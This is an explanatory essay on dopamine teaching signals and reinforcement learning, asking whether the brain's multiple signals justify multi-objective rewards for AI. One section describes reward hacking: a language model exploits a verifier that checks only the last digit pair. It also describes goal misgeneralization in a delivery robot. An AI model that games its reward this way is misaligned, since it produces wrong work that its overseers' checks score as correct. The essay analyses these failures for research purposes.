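# The Brain's Multiple Teaching Signals and Multi-Objective Reward for AI

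## Reward, value and teaching signals

Reinforcement learning trains a system, such as a robot, a game-playing program or a language model, by scoring what it does. An engineer supplies a reward, a number that arrives after each action, and a learning algorithm changes the system so that it collects more reward over time. Since the 1990s neuroscientists have used the same mathematics to describe how animals learn, because certain brain cells that release dopamine behave much like one quantity in the algorithm. Their description began with a single number, but later recordings found dopamine signals that follow threat, novelty and movement as well as reward. Meanwhile, some AI researchers have replaced the single reward with several. To judge whether the biology is useful to engineers, we need to distinguish reward, value and teaching signals, which people often confuse.

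### The learning loop

A mouse is in a maze with food at one end. At each moment, its *state* is its position and whatever it can see and smell there. It takes an *action*, such as turning left, which puts it in a new state and brings a *reward*, such as 10 for reaching the food and 0 everywhere else. The mouse's *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in every state. Learning means changing the policy to increase reward over the long run. A chess program fits the same description, with board positions as states, moves as actions and a reward of 1 for a win.

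"Over the long run" needs a definition. The *discounted return* from a given moment is the sum of all the rewards from then on, with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets how much less:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, food worth 10 that arrives on the third step adds 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1 to the return. Discounting makes early food worth more than late food, and it keeps the sum finite in tasks that never end.

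Nearly every reward in the maze is 0, which makes the problem hard. The mouse gets no penalty for a wrong turn until it reaches a dead end many steps later, and by then it has made a dozen other choices that might be to blame. The usual remedy is to learn the *value* of each state as well as the policy. A state's value is an estimate of the return the learner will collect from that state onward if it keeps to its present policy. An empty corridor that leads to the food has a reward of 0 but a high value. The part of a learning system that estimates value is the *critic*. In an "actor–critic" system, a separate part, the actor, holds the policy.

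Value is a prediction of future reward, so it can be wrong, unlike the record of a reward just received. Most of the work in reinforcement learning goes into improving this prediction.

### The temporal-difference error

A critic could wait until the end of each run, add up the rewards and correct its estimates then. Temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto brought into psychology and biology in the early 1980s, makes a correction after every step instead. It relies on a consistency condition: the value of a state ought to equal the reward on the next step plus the discounted value of the state that follows. Where the two sides disagree, the gap is the temporal-difference error, δ (delta):

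δ = r + γV(next state) − V(state)

Here V(state) is the old prediction. The quantity r + γV(next state) is a better-informed prediction of the same thing, since it includes one step of real experience. The critic then moves the old prediction a fraction α (alpha) of the way towards the new one:

new V(state) = V(state) + αδ

Suppose the mouse stands at a junction to which its critic assigns a value of 4. It turns left into a corridor and finds nothing there, so r = 0. The corridor itself has a value of 10, because on earlier runs the food lay one step further on. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1:

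δ = 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 4 = 5

new V(junction) = 4 + 0.1 × 5 = 4.5

On the next visit the error is 4.5 and the value rises to 4.95. The value keeps rising in smaller and smaller steps towards 9, where δ reaches zero and learning stops. The mouse has never eaten at the junction. The estimate there improved only because the estimate for the next position was already good, and repeating this process carries value backwards from the food through the maze. The actor can also learn from δ, since a positive error makes the left turn more likely next time and a negative error makes it less likely.

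When the mouse takes the last step, from the corridor to the food, the reward is 10 and the run ends, so the next value is 0 and δ = 10 + 0 − 10 = 0. A fully predicted reward produces no error. If the food is missing, δ = 0 + 0 − 10 = −10, and the error occurs at the moment the mouse expected the food.

The temporal-difference error is one form of *reward prediction error* (RPE), the difference between the reward received or newly expected and the reward predicted. It is also a *teaching signal*, a broader term for any signal that changes what a learner does or predicts later. A teaching signal can differ greatly from the reward. In the maze, the teaching signal is zero at the food, where the reward is 10, and 5 at the junction, where the reward is zero.

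### Dopamine as one broadcast error

Most of the dopamine neurons relevant here are in two small regions of the midbrain, the ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra. In the 1980s and 1990s, the physiologist Wolfram Schultz and his collaborators recorded from these neurons one at a time in awake monkeys. In one task, a light came on, the monkey touched a lever, and it then received a drop of fruit juice.

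Early in training, most of the neurons gave a short burst just after the juice. After several days the monkey reached for the lever as soon as the light came on, and the neurons now fired at the light and no longer responded to the juice. When the monkey made a mistake and no juice came, firing dropped below its resting rate just when the juice would have arrived. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, pointed out that the prediction error δ behaves the same way. Unpredicted juice gives a positive error, predicted juice gives none, and missing juice gives a negative one. The error is also positive at the light, because nothing predicts when the light will come on, so expected reward jumps at that moment. In their simulation, which had cues at steps 10 and 20 of each trial and a reward at step 60, the model's error moved from the reward to the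 earliest cue over repeated trials.

None of this requires every dopamine neuron to carry the same error, but there were other reasons to think they did. Schultz and colleagues described the responses as relatively homogeneous. They found each response in 55 to 80 per cent of the neurons, different neurons responded in the same manner, and apple and juice had similar effects. Puffs of air to the hand and drops of salt water in the mouth did not set off the bursts. Novel stimuli did, though usually for only a few presentations. The anatomy also seemed suited to broadcasting one signal. Many brain regions send inputs to a small population of dopamine cells, whose branching axons each make about 500,000 contacts with other neurons. And the algorithm requires a single number, delivered to every place where predictions or policies change. Researchers traditionally assumed that such a teaching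 signal had to be uniform. *Distributional coding of associative learning in discrete populations of midbrain dopamine neurons* (Avvisati, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) describes this assumption and presents evidence against uniformity.

Dopamine responses in monkeys have continued to match δ well. *Updating dopamine reward signals*, a later review, describes a task with several steps and rewards in which the neurons' responses quantitatively tracked the temporal-difference error, rising and falling with the gap between the sum of future rewards and its prediction. But such experiments mostly vary the timing and amount of reward, so they are a much stronger test of whether dopamine resembles δ than of whether all dopamine neurons are alike.

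The place to look for differences is where the axons end. Many of them end in the *striatum*, the main entrance to the basal ganglia, a group of deep brain structures that help select actions. Three parts of it will come up repeatedly:

- The *ventral striatum*, which includes the nucleus accumbens, has a role in evaluating outcomes. Models that map the actor–critic scheme onto the brain usually put the critic here.
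- The *dorsal striatum* has more to do with choosing actions, and the same models put the actor here. Its inner side supports actions aimed at a particular outcome, and its outer side supports habits.
- The *tail of the striatum* is the rearmost part. Its dopamine input responds to threat, novelty and movement more than to reward.

On the broadcast account all three receive the same δ and differ only in what they do with it.

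### How a language model gets its reward

For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next piece of text, though the reward often arrives only once, for a whole response. That reward comes from either a learned reward model or a verifier. A *learned reward model* is a second network that engineers train on human judgements, typically choices between two responses to the same prompt, to predict which response people would prefer. Its score serves as the reward. A *verifier* is a program that checks the response. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) describes the usual set-up, in which a rule-based verifier compares each output with a reference solution and returns a single number. In mathematics and coding, that number is often 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) gives symbolic checkers and software test suites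 as examples of such verifiers.

Many of these methods don't use a critic. The model writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and the algorithm compares each response's reward with the group's average. If two of eight responses are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25. The correct responses are then 0.75 above the average and the other six are 0.25 below it. The algorithm rescales these differences by the spread of rewards in the group, and training raises the probability of the responses above the average and lowers that of the rest. The average serves the same purpose as the value estimate in the maze, so the model again learns from the difference between actual and expected reward. The learning rule receives only one number about a response's quality, however long the response is.

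### A reward with more than one entry

Schultz and colleagues doubted from the start that a scalar error signal would be enough for an animal outside the laboratory. They warned that an animal with only this signal might learn to approach food when it is thirsty. They expected other brain structures to supply information about what kind of reward had arrived.

A *vector reward* keeps that detail by giving one number for each objective. For example, a sandwich might score 5 for food and 0 for water, and a glass of water 0 for food and 5 for water. Adding up each option's scores makes the two equal, however hungry or thirsty a person is. With separate scores, a thirsty person can give water full weight and food a fifth, which makes the water worth 5 and the sandwich worth 1. *Reward Bases* (Millidge, Song and colleagues, 2024) models animals this way, with separate rewards and prediction errors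 for food and water, and weights that follow hunger and thirst. The person or animal still has to choose one option, so some rule must turn the scores into a single ranking. A rule that turns them into one number is called a *scalarization*.

### Two ways for training to go wrong

*Reward hacking* is behaviour that scores higher on the reward used in training but does worse by the intended standard. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) gives a simple example. A language model has to replace every digit in its input according to a fixed rule and join the results, and an answer counts as correct only if all of it is right. However, the verifier checks only the last pair. A response that gets only that pair right therefore receives full reward, while one that gets only that pair wrong receives none, although it is much closer to what the designer wanted.

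Training cannot fix this by itself. The model writes eight responses to each prompt. If some are correct and the rest are hacks, all eight earn the same reward, so none scores above the average and the group contributes nothing to the update. The experiment needs separate audits to get any information about true correctness. *Soft-SVeRL* describes rewards from exact checkers as reliable and not directly manipulable by the model. That may be fair where the check is exact, but if a checker already passes wrong answers, a model can earn reward for them without manipulating it.

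*Goal robustness* is how well a system's learned goal stays as intended when conditions differ from training. It can fail even when the reward is perfect. Suppose a delivery robot earns 1 for each parcel it leaves at the loading bay and 0 otherwise, with no scoring errors. In every building where it trains, the loading bay is at the north end, so "take the parcel to the loading bay" and "take the parcel north" earn the same reward on every run. If the robot has learned to go north, no one will notice until it enters a building with the bay on the south side, where it will drive competently to the wrong place.

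In the digit task, the score is wrong and the model exploits it. The robot learned the wrong lesson even though its score was right every time. A better verifier would fix the digit task but wouldn't help the robot, which needs more varied buildings or something else in its training that separates the bay from the direction. A change to the reward can therefore help with one of these failures but not the other, so anyone who claims that several rewards are "safer" than one has to specify which failure they mean.

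Objectives should also be distinguished from teaching signals in the brain. An animal may have several objectives, such as food, water and safety, and give something up to get each of them. Or it may have several teaching signals, some of which shape its behaviour without being things it seeks. For example, in *Dopamine role in learning and action inference*, Bogacz (2020) proposes that dopamine in the habit system signals the difference between the action an animal chose and its habitual one. This signal could build habits without making any outcome more desirable.

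If the brain has several objectives, that would suggest giving an AI system a vector reward, whereas several teaching signals might suggest keeping one reward and adding other signals that only help the system learn. The two questions are therefore whether the brain has several objectives or only several learning signals, and whether copying either arrangement would make an AI system's reward harder to hack or its learned goals more robust.

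## What the brain's different dopamine signals teach

Researchers have recorded dopamine that follows an animal's own movements, the order of two meaningless cues, the flavour of milk and the smell of something new, although on the broadcast account every part of the striatum receives the same reward prediction error. The recordings alone don't show that this dopamine teaches anything. For example, it could rise during a movement because it helps to drive the movement. To show that a signal teaches, an experimenter has to change it and find that the animal behaves differently *later*.

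Researchers can change a dopamine signal with optogenetics, in which light from a thin implanted fibre switches genetically modified neurons on or off. They can also kill the neurons that carry the signal, but this is a cruder test because it removes everything those neurons do, including any immediate effect on behaviour.

### Action prediction errors

An action prediction error (APE) is the difference between the action an animal takes and how strongly the situation predicted that action. Reward does not enter into it. In a simple model, each situation has a stored strength A, between 0 and 1, for each possible action. When the animal acts, the strength for that action changes:

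APE = 1 − A

new A = A + ε × APE

Suppose a mouse hears a high tone and turns left, and the stored strength for "left" is 0.5. The APE is 0.5, and with a learning rate ε of 0.01, the strength rises to 0.505. After about 160 left turns to the same tone, the strength is 0.9 and the APE has shrunk to 0.1. These numbers would be the same even if turning left had never earned the mouse a reward.

In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) looked for this quantity in the tail of the striatum. Mice poked a central port with their noses, heard half a second of overlapping tones, and then chose the left or right port. One port gave a drop of water when most of the tones were low (5–10 kHz), and the other did when most were high (20–40 kHz).

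The team first tested whether mice need the tail of the striatum to learn the task by destroying it in 11 mice before training and comparing them with 10 controls. The mice with lesions learned more slowly (Cohen's d = 2.04) and reached a lower peak performance (d = 1.70). Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread, and researchers usually call 0.8 large. Killing only the dopamine neurons that project to the tail also slowed learning (d = 1.71) and lowered peak performance (d = 2.39) in nine mice compared with five controls. These mice still moved between the ports as fast as the controls did. Groups this small give imprecise estimates, and the experimenters knew which mice had received each treatment, although software ran the task.

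They then recorded dopamine with a fluorescent sensor, in the tail of the striatum in ten mice and the ventral striatum in seven. Ventral dopamine rose when water arrived and dipped when it didn't. Tail dopamine barely responded to the outcome. It rose when the mouse set off towards the side opposite the recorded half of the brain, even if the experimenters left out the tone.

A signal that only tracked movement would look the same so far, but an APE should shrink as the mouse comes to make the same choice each time it hears a given sound. The tail response did shrink between the first and last training sessions (d = 1.19, nine mice), while the ventral response to the cue grew (d = 1.25, seven mice). Changes in the mice's speed and turning angle did not account for the decline in the tail response. The tail response was also smaller when a mouse had made the same choice the last time it heard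 that sound.

The team then replaced one familiar tone with white noise while still requiring the same movement. The mice had practised the movement well but had not learned to associate it with white noise. The tail response rose (d = 1.81, six mice), as an APE should, and the ventral response to the cue fell (d = 1.04, seven mice), as an RPE should. Unexpectedly large or missing rewards did not significantly affect the tail response.

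These recordings warrant some caution. Task events explained a median of only 5.5 per cent of the variation in tail dopamine over a whole session, compared with 31.3 per cent in the ventral striatum, though the sessions included long idle stretches. The team also excluded eight mice because their intended tail recordings showed reward responses. Microscopy on six of them confirmed that the fibres had missed the tail. The exclusions were therefore probably right, but they make the absence of reward responses in the remaining mice less informative.

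The best evidence that this signal drives learning comes from stimulation. On trials where the tones pointed to one particular side, the team used light to release extra dopamine in the tail of the striatum on the opposite side of the brain while the mouse was at the central port. Over the session, mice increasingly chose the side the tones had pointed to (d = 1.46 in ten mice at the lower light power, 2.07 in seven at the higher). The bias built up gradually, as expected if the dopamine was affecting learning, and the light did not shift choices toward that side on the trials when it was on. Stimulating the ventral striatum at the same moment had no significant effect, nor did stimulating the tail at the moment of the outcome.

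In a separate free-choice test, the pattern reversed. Mice came to prefer a port where they received ventral stimulation, but tail stimulation did not affect their choices. They also neither sought nor avoided a place where they received tail stimulation. So tail dopamine can change a mouse's behavior even though the mouse doesn't work to get it.

An APE cannot teach the task alone, because it strengthens whatever the animal already does. In simulations by Greenstreet and colleagues, a learner with only APEs began by choosing left and right at random and kept doing so. A learner with only RPEs mastered the task, and one with both mastered it faster. RPEs first made the correct choice more common, and APEs then strengthened it because it was common.

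This account predicts that the tail matters only later in training. Silencing the tail's output neurons in real mice made no difference early on, but the effect began to grow once the mice chose correctly on about 65 per cent of trials. In expert mice, shutting down the tail impaired performance, but shutting down the inner part of the dorsal striatum did not. The simulation reproduced this shift only when the team added the assumption that action strengths learned from reward prediction errors fade once those errors become small.

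On this view, reward determines which habits form, and the APE then preserves them whether or not the reward continues. Greenstreet and colleagues cite work on the equivalent region in primates, where links between stimuli and actions lasted more than 100 days without reinforcement. That stability is useful when the habit is good, but an APE would preserve a bad habit just as well.

### Errors about cues and flavours

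APEs ignore reward, but the animals were still working for water. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, tested whether dopamine follows prediction errors when there is no reward at all. They used a procedure called sensory preconditioning, which has three phases:

1. A rat experiences cue A followed by cue B, and cue C followed by cue D. None of them leads to anything.
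2. Cue B now comes before a food pellet, while cue D still leads to nothing.
3. The experimenters present A and C again. Neither has ever come just before food, so a rat that checks the food port more during A must have learned in the first phase that A leads to B.

Six control rats did check the port more during A than during C.

In the first phase there is no reward, so a standard RPE should be zero throughout. Yet in 14 rats, dopamine rose at all four cues in the nucleus accumbens (part of the ventral striatum) and the inner part of the dorsal striatum. The responses faded with repetition, as a response to novelty would. But they faded faster and further for B and D, which another cue predicted, than for A and C, which no cue predicted.

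The team ran two more tests to check whether the rats had simply got used to some cues more than others. In another five rats, they reversed the order so that B came before A. The response to B returned at once, even though B was by then familiar. In six more, they swapped the partners so that A led to D and C led to B. The response to these second cues rose again one to three seconds after they began, although each cue was familiar and still came second. Dopamine in the accumbens was therefore sensitive to which cue the rat had reason to expect. In the second phase, the same recording sites showed ordinary RPEs for food.

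Costa and colleagues recorded dopamine but did not manipulate it. Their causal evidence comes from earlier optogenetic experiments in a similar task, which showed that dopamine activity was necessary and sufficient for rats to learn links between neutral cues. Those experiments did not establish whether dopamine was acting as an error signal or merely had to be present for learning to happen. The new recordings favour an error signal, but the case that this signal causes learning depends on combining them with the earlier experiments.

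The control rats' dopamine responses in the third phase fit less well, because they were about the same for A and C even though the rats behaved differently towards the two cues. By contrast, Sadacca et al., in *Midbrain dopamine neurons compute inferred and cached value prediction errors*, found that dopamine neurons fired similarly to cues whose value rats had learned directly and cues whose value they could only infer. Costa and colleagues suggest that the firing of dopamine neurons and the release of dopamine in the striatum may sometimes not match.

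Dopamine neurons also respond when a reward changes in kind but not in value. Takahashi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors*, gave rats chocolate or vanilla milk and switched the flavour at intervals. The rats liked both flavours equally and the amount stayed the same, so a standard RPE would be zero. In five control rats, reward-responsive neurons in the ventral tegmental area fired more just after a switch, then settled as the rats got used to the new flavour. Neurons in the same group also responded to extra or missing drops of milk.

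Damage to two other brain areas disrupted these *identity prediction errors* in opposite ways. After lesions to the hippocampus, the neurons responded to neither a new flavour nor a new amount. After lesions to the orbitofrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead, firing stayed high long after a switch, as though the new flavour never became expected. Takahashi and colleagues conclude that the orbitofrontal cortex is an important source of the flavour prediction. The lesion results provide little evidence about what the dopamine does next, but the team cites earlier experiments in which brief changes in dopamine were necessary and sufficient for learning to predict specific rewards.

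Knowing the flavour lets an animal adjust when its needs change, as does keeping separate scores for food and water. A rat that has learned that the left port gives chocolate milk can work out, after drinking its fill, that the port is now worth less. Errors about flavours and neutral cues would thus improve the animal's predictions of what comes next, which it can use for whatever goal it has at the time.

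### Novelty

Researchers have long known that dopamine neurons respond to new stimuli, even though a new stimulus has never led to reward. A popular explanation was that the brain optimistically gives anything unfamiliar a positive value until experience lowers it, which encourages the animal to explore. If so, the response should appear in the ventral striatum, where dopamine best matches the RPE.

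Menegas, Babayan and colleagues (2017), in *Opposite initialization to novel cues in dopamine signaling*, found the reverse. They measured calcium, a marker of neural activity, in dopamine axons while mice smelled new odours. Axons in the tail of the striatum responded strongly from the start (12 mice). Axons in the ventral striatum showed no significant response, even on the first presentation (13 mice). Over the next 30 presentations, the tail response declined. The ventral axons slowly began responding to odours that predicted water, which took about two weeks in untrained mice. In mice that had already learned many odours, the tail response declined much less for a new odour that predicted a puff of air than for an odour that predicted nothing.

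These mice made no major body movements when they smelled a new odour, so an APE is unlikely to explain the tail response. The tail seems to receive more than one dopamine signal. Greenstreet and colleagues also saw responses to threat in the same mice that showed APEs, and they suggest that separate groups of neurons may carry the two signals. The studies disagree about reward, since Menegas and colleagues found that tail axons responded to water. Greenstreet and colleagues had moved their water valves outside the box and muffled them, because earlier work suggested that neurons in the tail respond to the valves' click. Sound may therefore explain some of the disagreement.

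In *Striatal dopamine explains novelty-induced behavioral dynamics and individual variability in threat prediction*, Akiti, Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues (2022) then tested what the dopamine signal in the tail of the striatum does. They put a new object in a large arena that mice could explore freely. Every mouse began cautiously, approaching nose first with its tail behind it. Some later relaxed and let their tails come near the object, while others kept away. Mice whose dopamine neurons projecting to the tail of the striatum had been killed spent more time near the object and relaxed more often than controls (17 mice in each group). Among 15 intact mice, those with larger dopamine responses in this region tended to spend less time near the object.

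The team explains this with a temporal-difference model that predicts threat instead of reward. The new object starts with a threat estimate based on how physically striking it is, before anything bad has happened. Suppose this estimate is 4, the estimate for the floor nearby is 0, and the discount factor and learning rate are 0.9 and 0.1, as in the maze. When the mouse steps from the floor to the object:

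δ = 0 + 0.9 × 4 − 0 = 3.6

new threat estimate for the floor = 0 + 0.1 × 3.6 = 0.36

Nothing happens at the object, so the estimate for the object falls to 3.6. On the next visit, the estimate for the floor rises again, to about 0.65. The mouse becomes more wary of approaching even as the object proves harmless. If the mouse keeps visiting, both estimates eventually fall to zero. But if the estimate for the floor first rises high enough to keep the mouse away, the mouse never finds out that the object is safe.

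This model accounts for both the bold and the timid mice, but so does an alternative that Akiti and colleagues tried, in which dopamine signals how noteworthy the object is. The ablation result, like any lesion result, also can't separate a lasting effect of dopamine on learning from an immediate effect on caution. The recordings help a little, because after the team adjusted for the passage of time, the size of a dopamine response was related to how the mouse approached on its *next* visit but not on the current one.

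The division between the tail and the ventral striatum is less clear than it looked in 2017. Costa and colleagues found that new cues triggered dopamine responses in the accumbens of rats. *Novelty Influences Dopamine Responses to Conditioned and Unconditioned Aversive Stimuli* reports that new stimuli increased dopamine release in the core of the accumbens and changed the responses to other, familiar cues. Both studies measured dopamine release, whereas Menegas and colleagues measured activity in the axons, which may partly explain the difference.

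Experiments in the accumbens also provide direct causal evidence. Animals that have grown used to a cue before it predicts anything are slower to learn about it later, an effect called latent inhibition. *Dopamine signaling in the nucleus accumbens core mediates latent inhibition* (2022) used optogenetics to alter the dopamine response to a cue during this early period, which increased or decreased later learning about the cue, depending on the manipulation. Novelty dopamine in the accumbens therefore seems to control how much an animal will learn about something. A computational study, *Dopamine encoding of novelty facilitates efficient uncertainty-driven exploration*, proposes that fast novelty responses also help the brain track its uncertainty and so decide what to explore.

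### Information about a reward

Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009), in *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*, let two monkeys ask for a prediction, which the animals in the experiments so far could not do. On each trial, a monkey had an equal chance of receiving a large or a small drink of water, and nothing it did could change which it got. It chose between two coloured targets by looking at one. The first target brought up a shape that revealed the size of the drink a couple of seconds early, while the second brought up a shape that gave no information about the size.

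One monkey chose the informative target about 80 per cent of the time and the other nearly always. They may have enjoyed the water more when they could prepare for it, so in a second task every trial gave the information well before the water, and the monkeys chose only whether to get the information immediately or after a delay. They still preferred to get it immediately, and when the experimenters switched the colours of the targets, the monkeys switched their choices.

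The standard RPE doesn't predict this preference. If the large drink counts as 10 and the small one as 0, with no discounting, both targets have the same average value of 5. After the informative target, the shape produces an error of +5 or −5, which averages to zero, so a learner trained only on the water should be indifferent between the targets.

Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka recorded from 47 dopamine neurons that responded to the value of water. On average, these neurons also responded more to the informative target than to the uninformative one. In a randomly chosen pair of trials, one with each target, a typical neuron fired more for the informative target about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The difference was larger in the monkey with the stronger preference for the informative target. In the other monkey, it was larger in the sessions when that preference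 was stronger.

Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka propose that the brain treats information as rewarding because learning from predictions requires predictive cues. They also describe a simpler possibility, that good news may please a monkey more than bad news disappoints it. If the shape for a large drink counts as +6 and the shape for a small one as −4, the informative target is worth an extra 1 on average, so the monkey could prefer it without wanting knowledge for its own sake. *The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice* develops an explanation based on savouring, the pleasure of looking forward to a reward, which prediction errors can modify. Its model accounts for a later experiment in which monkeys preferred a target that always gave information to one that gave it half the time, and preferred the half-time target to one that never did.

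Whatever the explanation, the monkeys chose information when they could, whereas the mice showed no interest in tail stimulation. The task does not show how much the monkeys wanted information, because both targets gave the same amount of water and the monkeys never had to give up water to get information. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka also did not manipulate the neurons, so their results cannot show that the dopamine response created the preference.

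### The signals compared

The table includes the ordinary RPE for comparison. The places are where researchers recorded or manipulated each signal, and it may occur elsewhere too.

| Signal | Place | What drives it | What it changes | Strength of causal evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward prediction error | Ventral striatum | Reward, or news of reward, that differs from the prediction | Values and choices | Strong: stimulation drew mice to a port (Greenstreet and colleagues) |
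| Action prediction error | Tail of the striatum | An action that the situation did not predict | How strongly a sound prompts an action | Strong: stimulation biased later choices, and ablation slowed learning (Greenstreet and colleagues) |
| Error about a neutral cue | Nucleus accumbens and inner dorsal striatum | A cue that the previous cue did not predict | Learned links between cues | Moderate: earlier optogenetic work altered this learning, but did not show that dopamine acts as an error (Costa and colleagues) |
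| Identity prediction error | Ventral tegmental area | A new flavour of equal value | Predictions of which reward is coming | Moderate: depends on earlier experiments (Takahashi and colleagues) |
| Novelty, tail | Tail of the striatum | New odours and objects | How soon a mouse relaxes near a new object | Moderate: ablation had an effect, but removed other tail signals too (Akiti and colleagues) |
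| Novelty, accumbens | Core of the nucleus accumbens | New cues | How readily an animal later learns about a cue | Strong: optogenetic changes altered later learning in both directions (*Dopamine signaling in the nucleus accumbens core mediates latent inhibition*) |
| Information | Ventral tegmental area and substantia nigra | An offer of early news about a reward | Possibly the preference for informative options | Weak: correlation only (Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka) |

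## When a teaching signal is also an objective

As dopamine in the tail of the striatum shows, a brain can have a teaching signal for something the animal doesn't want. Anyone who cites the variety of dopamine signals as a reason to give an AI system several rewards has to show what kind of variety it is. "Multiple signals" can mean at least three things:

- Neurons can all report on *one reward* but use different inputs, look ahead over different periods, or expect more or less of it.
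- An *auxiliary signal* improves learning but does not count when someone judges the final behaviour. Scales are auxiliary for a pianist whose only aim is to play well in concerts.
- A *terminal objective* is something the learner pursues for its own sake, so it gives up other things to get it. For a pianist who turns down concerts to spend more time on scales, the scales have become a terminal objective.

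An experimenter can test whether something is a terminal objective by checking whether a learner will still give up some other reward for it once learning has finished. Suppose a trained rat can press one lever for five drops of water, or another for four drops and a flash of light. If it keeps pressing the second lever, it is giving up a drop of water for the light. The light must never lead to anything else the rat wants, because otherwise the rat may value it only as a means to that thing. Learning must also be over, because a rat that is still learning has a good reason to give up some water to find out what the light predicts. The monkeys that chose early news about their drinks were given only part of this test, because they never had to give up any water for the news.

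If a rat gives up some food to get water, and some water to get food, the test shows that both matter to the rat. But a single reward that adds food and water together would produce the same choices, so it takes further evidence to show that the brain scores them separately.

### From varied responses to several objectives

The argument that varied dopamine responses reveal several objectives needs four premises:

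1. Dopamine neurons respond to different things.
2. These responses teach the animal something.
3. They teach it about different outcomes, and are not just parts of one prediction about reward.
4. The animal pursues those outcomes for their own sake.

Dopamine neurons are now known to carry a variety of signals. For example, Avvisati and colleagues recorded from 52 dopamine neurons in mice that had learned that a tone came before a reward. The activity of 16 neurons tracked the reward, 9 the tone, 17 licking and 8 other movements. Thirteen tracked more than one of these, and 20 tracked none. There is also good causal evidence that some dopamine signals, including the one in the tail of the striatum, act as teaching signals.

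The other two premises are much harder to defend. Very different responses could all help to predict a single reward. And even when a signal teaches about something other than that reward, the animal might not want that thing.

### One reward through many channels

According to The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, Nathaniel Daw, who models decision-making at Princeton University, ran into this problem when a collaborator, Ben Engelhard, brought him confusing recordings of dopamine neurons in mice. The mice had run down a virtual T-shaped maze with towers appearing on both sides, and earned water if they turned towards the side with more towers. During the run, different neurons responded to different things, such as the mouse's position, the direction of its view or a tower on one side. When the mouse received water, the neurons responded similarly. Daw first advised fitting the data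 to the standard reward prediction error model.

The *feature-specific* model does this by splitting the error into parts. It starts from an assumption common in AI, that a learner estimates value as a weighted sum of features of its situation:

V = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

Here φ is the strength of a feature, such as how many towers have appeared on the left, and w is its learned weight. If each dopamine neuron receives input about only one feature, it can compute only that feature's share of the error:

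δᵢ = r/N + wᵢ(γφᵢ(next) − φᵢ(now))

The N shares add up to the ordinary temporal-difference error. The table gives an invented example with three channels and no discounting, where the reward is 9 and each channel gets 3. A tower appears on the left, and the run later ends with or without the reward.

| Channel | Value before the tower | Value after the tower | Error at the tower | Error if the reward comes | Error if it doesn't |
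|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towers on the left | 3 | 5 | +2 | −2 | −5 |
| Position in the maze | 4 | 4 | 0 | −1 | −4 |
| Direction of view | 1 | 0 | −1 | +3 | 0 |
| Sum | 8 | 9 | +1 | 0 | −9 |

A researcher recording from the first channel would report a neuron that responds to towers, and one recording from the third would report a neuron that responds to turning. Yet there is only one reward, and each channel is 3 higher when the reward comes than when it doesn't. Neurons in the mice show the same pattern, since their responses vary along the way but they share a response to water.

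The model also predicts that a tower on the left will excite "left tower" neurons more when the left is already ahead, because it then makes a correct choice more likely. A plain response to towers would not show this difference. In recordings of 303 neurons in 20 mice, the cells that responded to towers did respond much more strongly in that case. In a neural network that learned the same task, some error channels also responded to a repeating pattern on the maze walls that had nothing to do with reward, so a dopamine neuron may likewise respond to something the animal neither wants nor needs to know about.

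In *Reward prediction error does not explain movement selectivity in DMS-projecting dopamine neurons*, Lee, Mattar and colleagues (2019) tried an explanation like this model for dopamine signals in the inner part of the dorsal striatum that follow the direction of a mouse's choice. They rejected it because reward errors did not account for how the signals followed the movement itself. The model also has trouble explaining the action prediction error in the tail of the striatum, because the sensors used to find it average over many axons, and averaging over many feature-specific neurons should bring back the ordinary reward error. The model is therefore much more convincing for differences between neighbouring neurons than for differences between the tail and the ventral striatum.

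Even when there is only one reward, a feature-specific signal can influence what an animal learns about it. In *Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories*, Pan-Vazquez, Sanchez Araujo and colleagues (2024) showed mice striped patterns on the left or right of a screen before the mice had earned any reward in the task. Dopamine axons in the inner dorsal striatum already responded to patterns on the opposite side. A novelty response would have faded over the 25 presentations, but this response did not. The mice later earned sugar water by turning a wheel to centre the pattern. Mice with larger early responses to patterns on one side came to rely more on the patterns on that side.

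The team also stimulated these axons whenever a pattern appeared on the opposite side. Performance on that side improved relative to the other, and the gap grew over early training. The light was on during the scored trials, so some of the benefit could have been an immediate effect of the stimulation. Pan-Vazquez and colleagues suggest that such signals make each part of the striatum favor certain features early in learning, which reduces the number of possible links to test. In this auxiliary role, the signals help the mouse learn sooner how to earn sugar water, which is still what it works for.

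### Optimists, pessimists and time scales

Dopamine neurons can also differ in their predictions of the same reward. The Champalimaud Foundation (2025) credits teams at DeepMind and Harvard with an account of this based on *distributional reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns the range of possible rewards as well as the average. One way to do this is to give each neuron separate learning rates for positive and negative errors. Suppose a cue leads to 0 or 10 drops of water with equal probability. A neuron with equal rates settles on a prediction of 5. A neuron that learns three times as fast from positive errors as from negative ones settles on 7.5, where the upward and downward corrections balance, since 3 × (10 − 7.5) = 7.5 − 0. A neuron with the opposite ratio settles on 2.5. If 6 drops then arrive, the three errors are +1, −1.5 and +3.5, so the same reward is less than one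 neuron predicted and more than the other two did. Together, the neurons' predictions describe the spread of rewards.

Evidence for this kind of code extends beyond dopamine neurons. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* (2024) reports similarly varied predictions in single neurons of the primate anterior cingulate cortex. Lowet, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning*, found that the mouse striatum encodes the spread of rewards, and that destroying its dopamine input disrupted this coding but left the coding of average value intact. All of these neurons encode information about how much reward will come, so they don't support the idea of a second objective.

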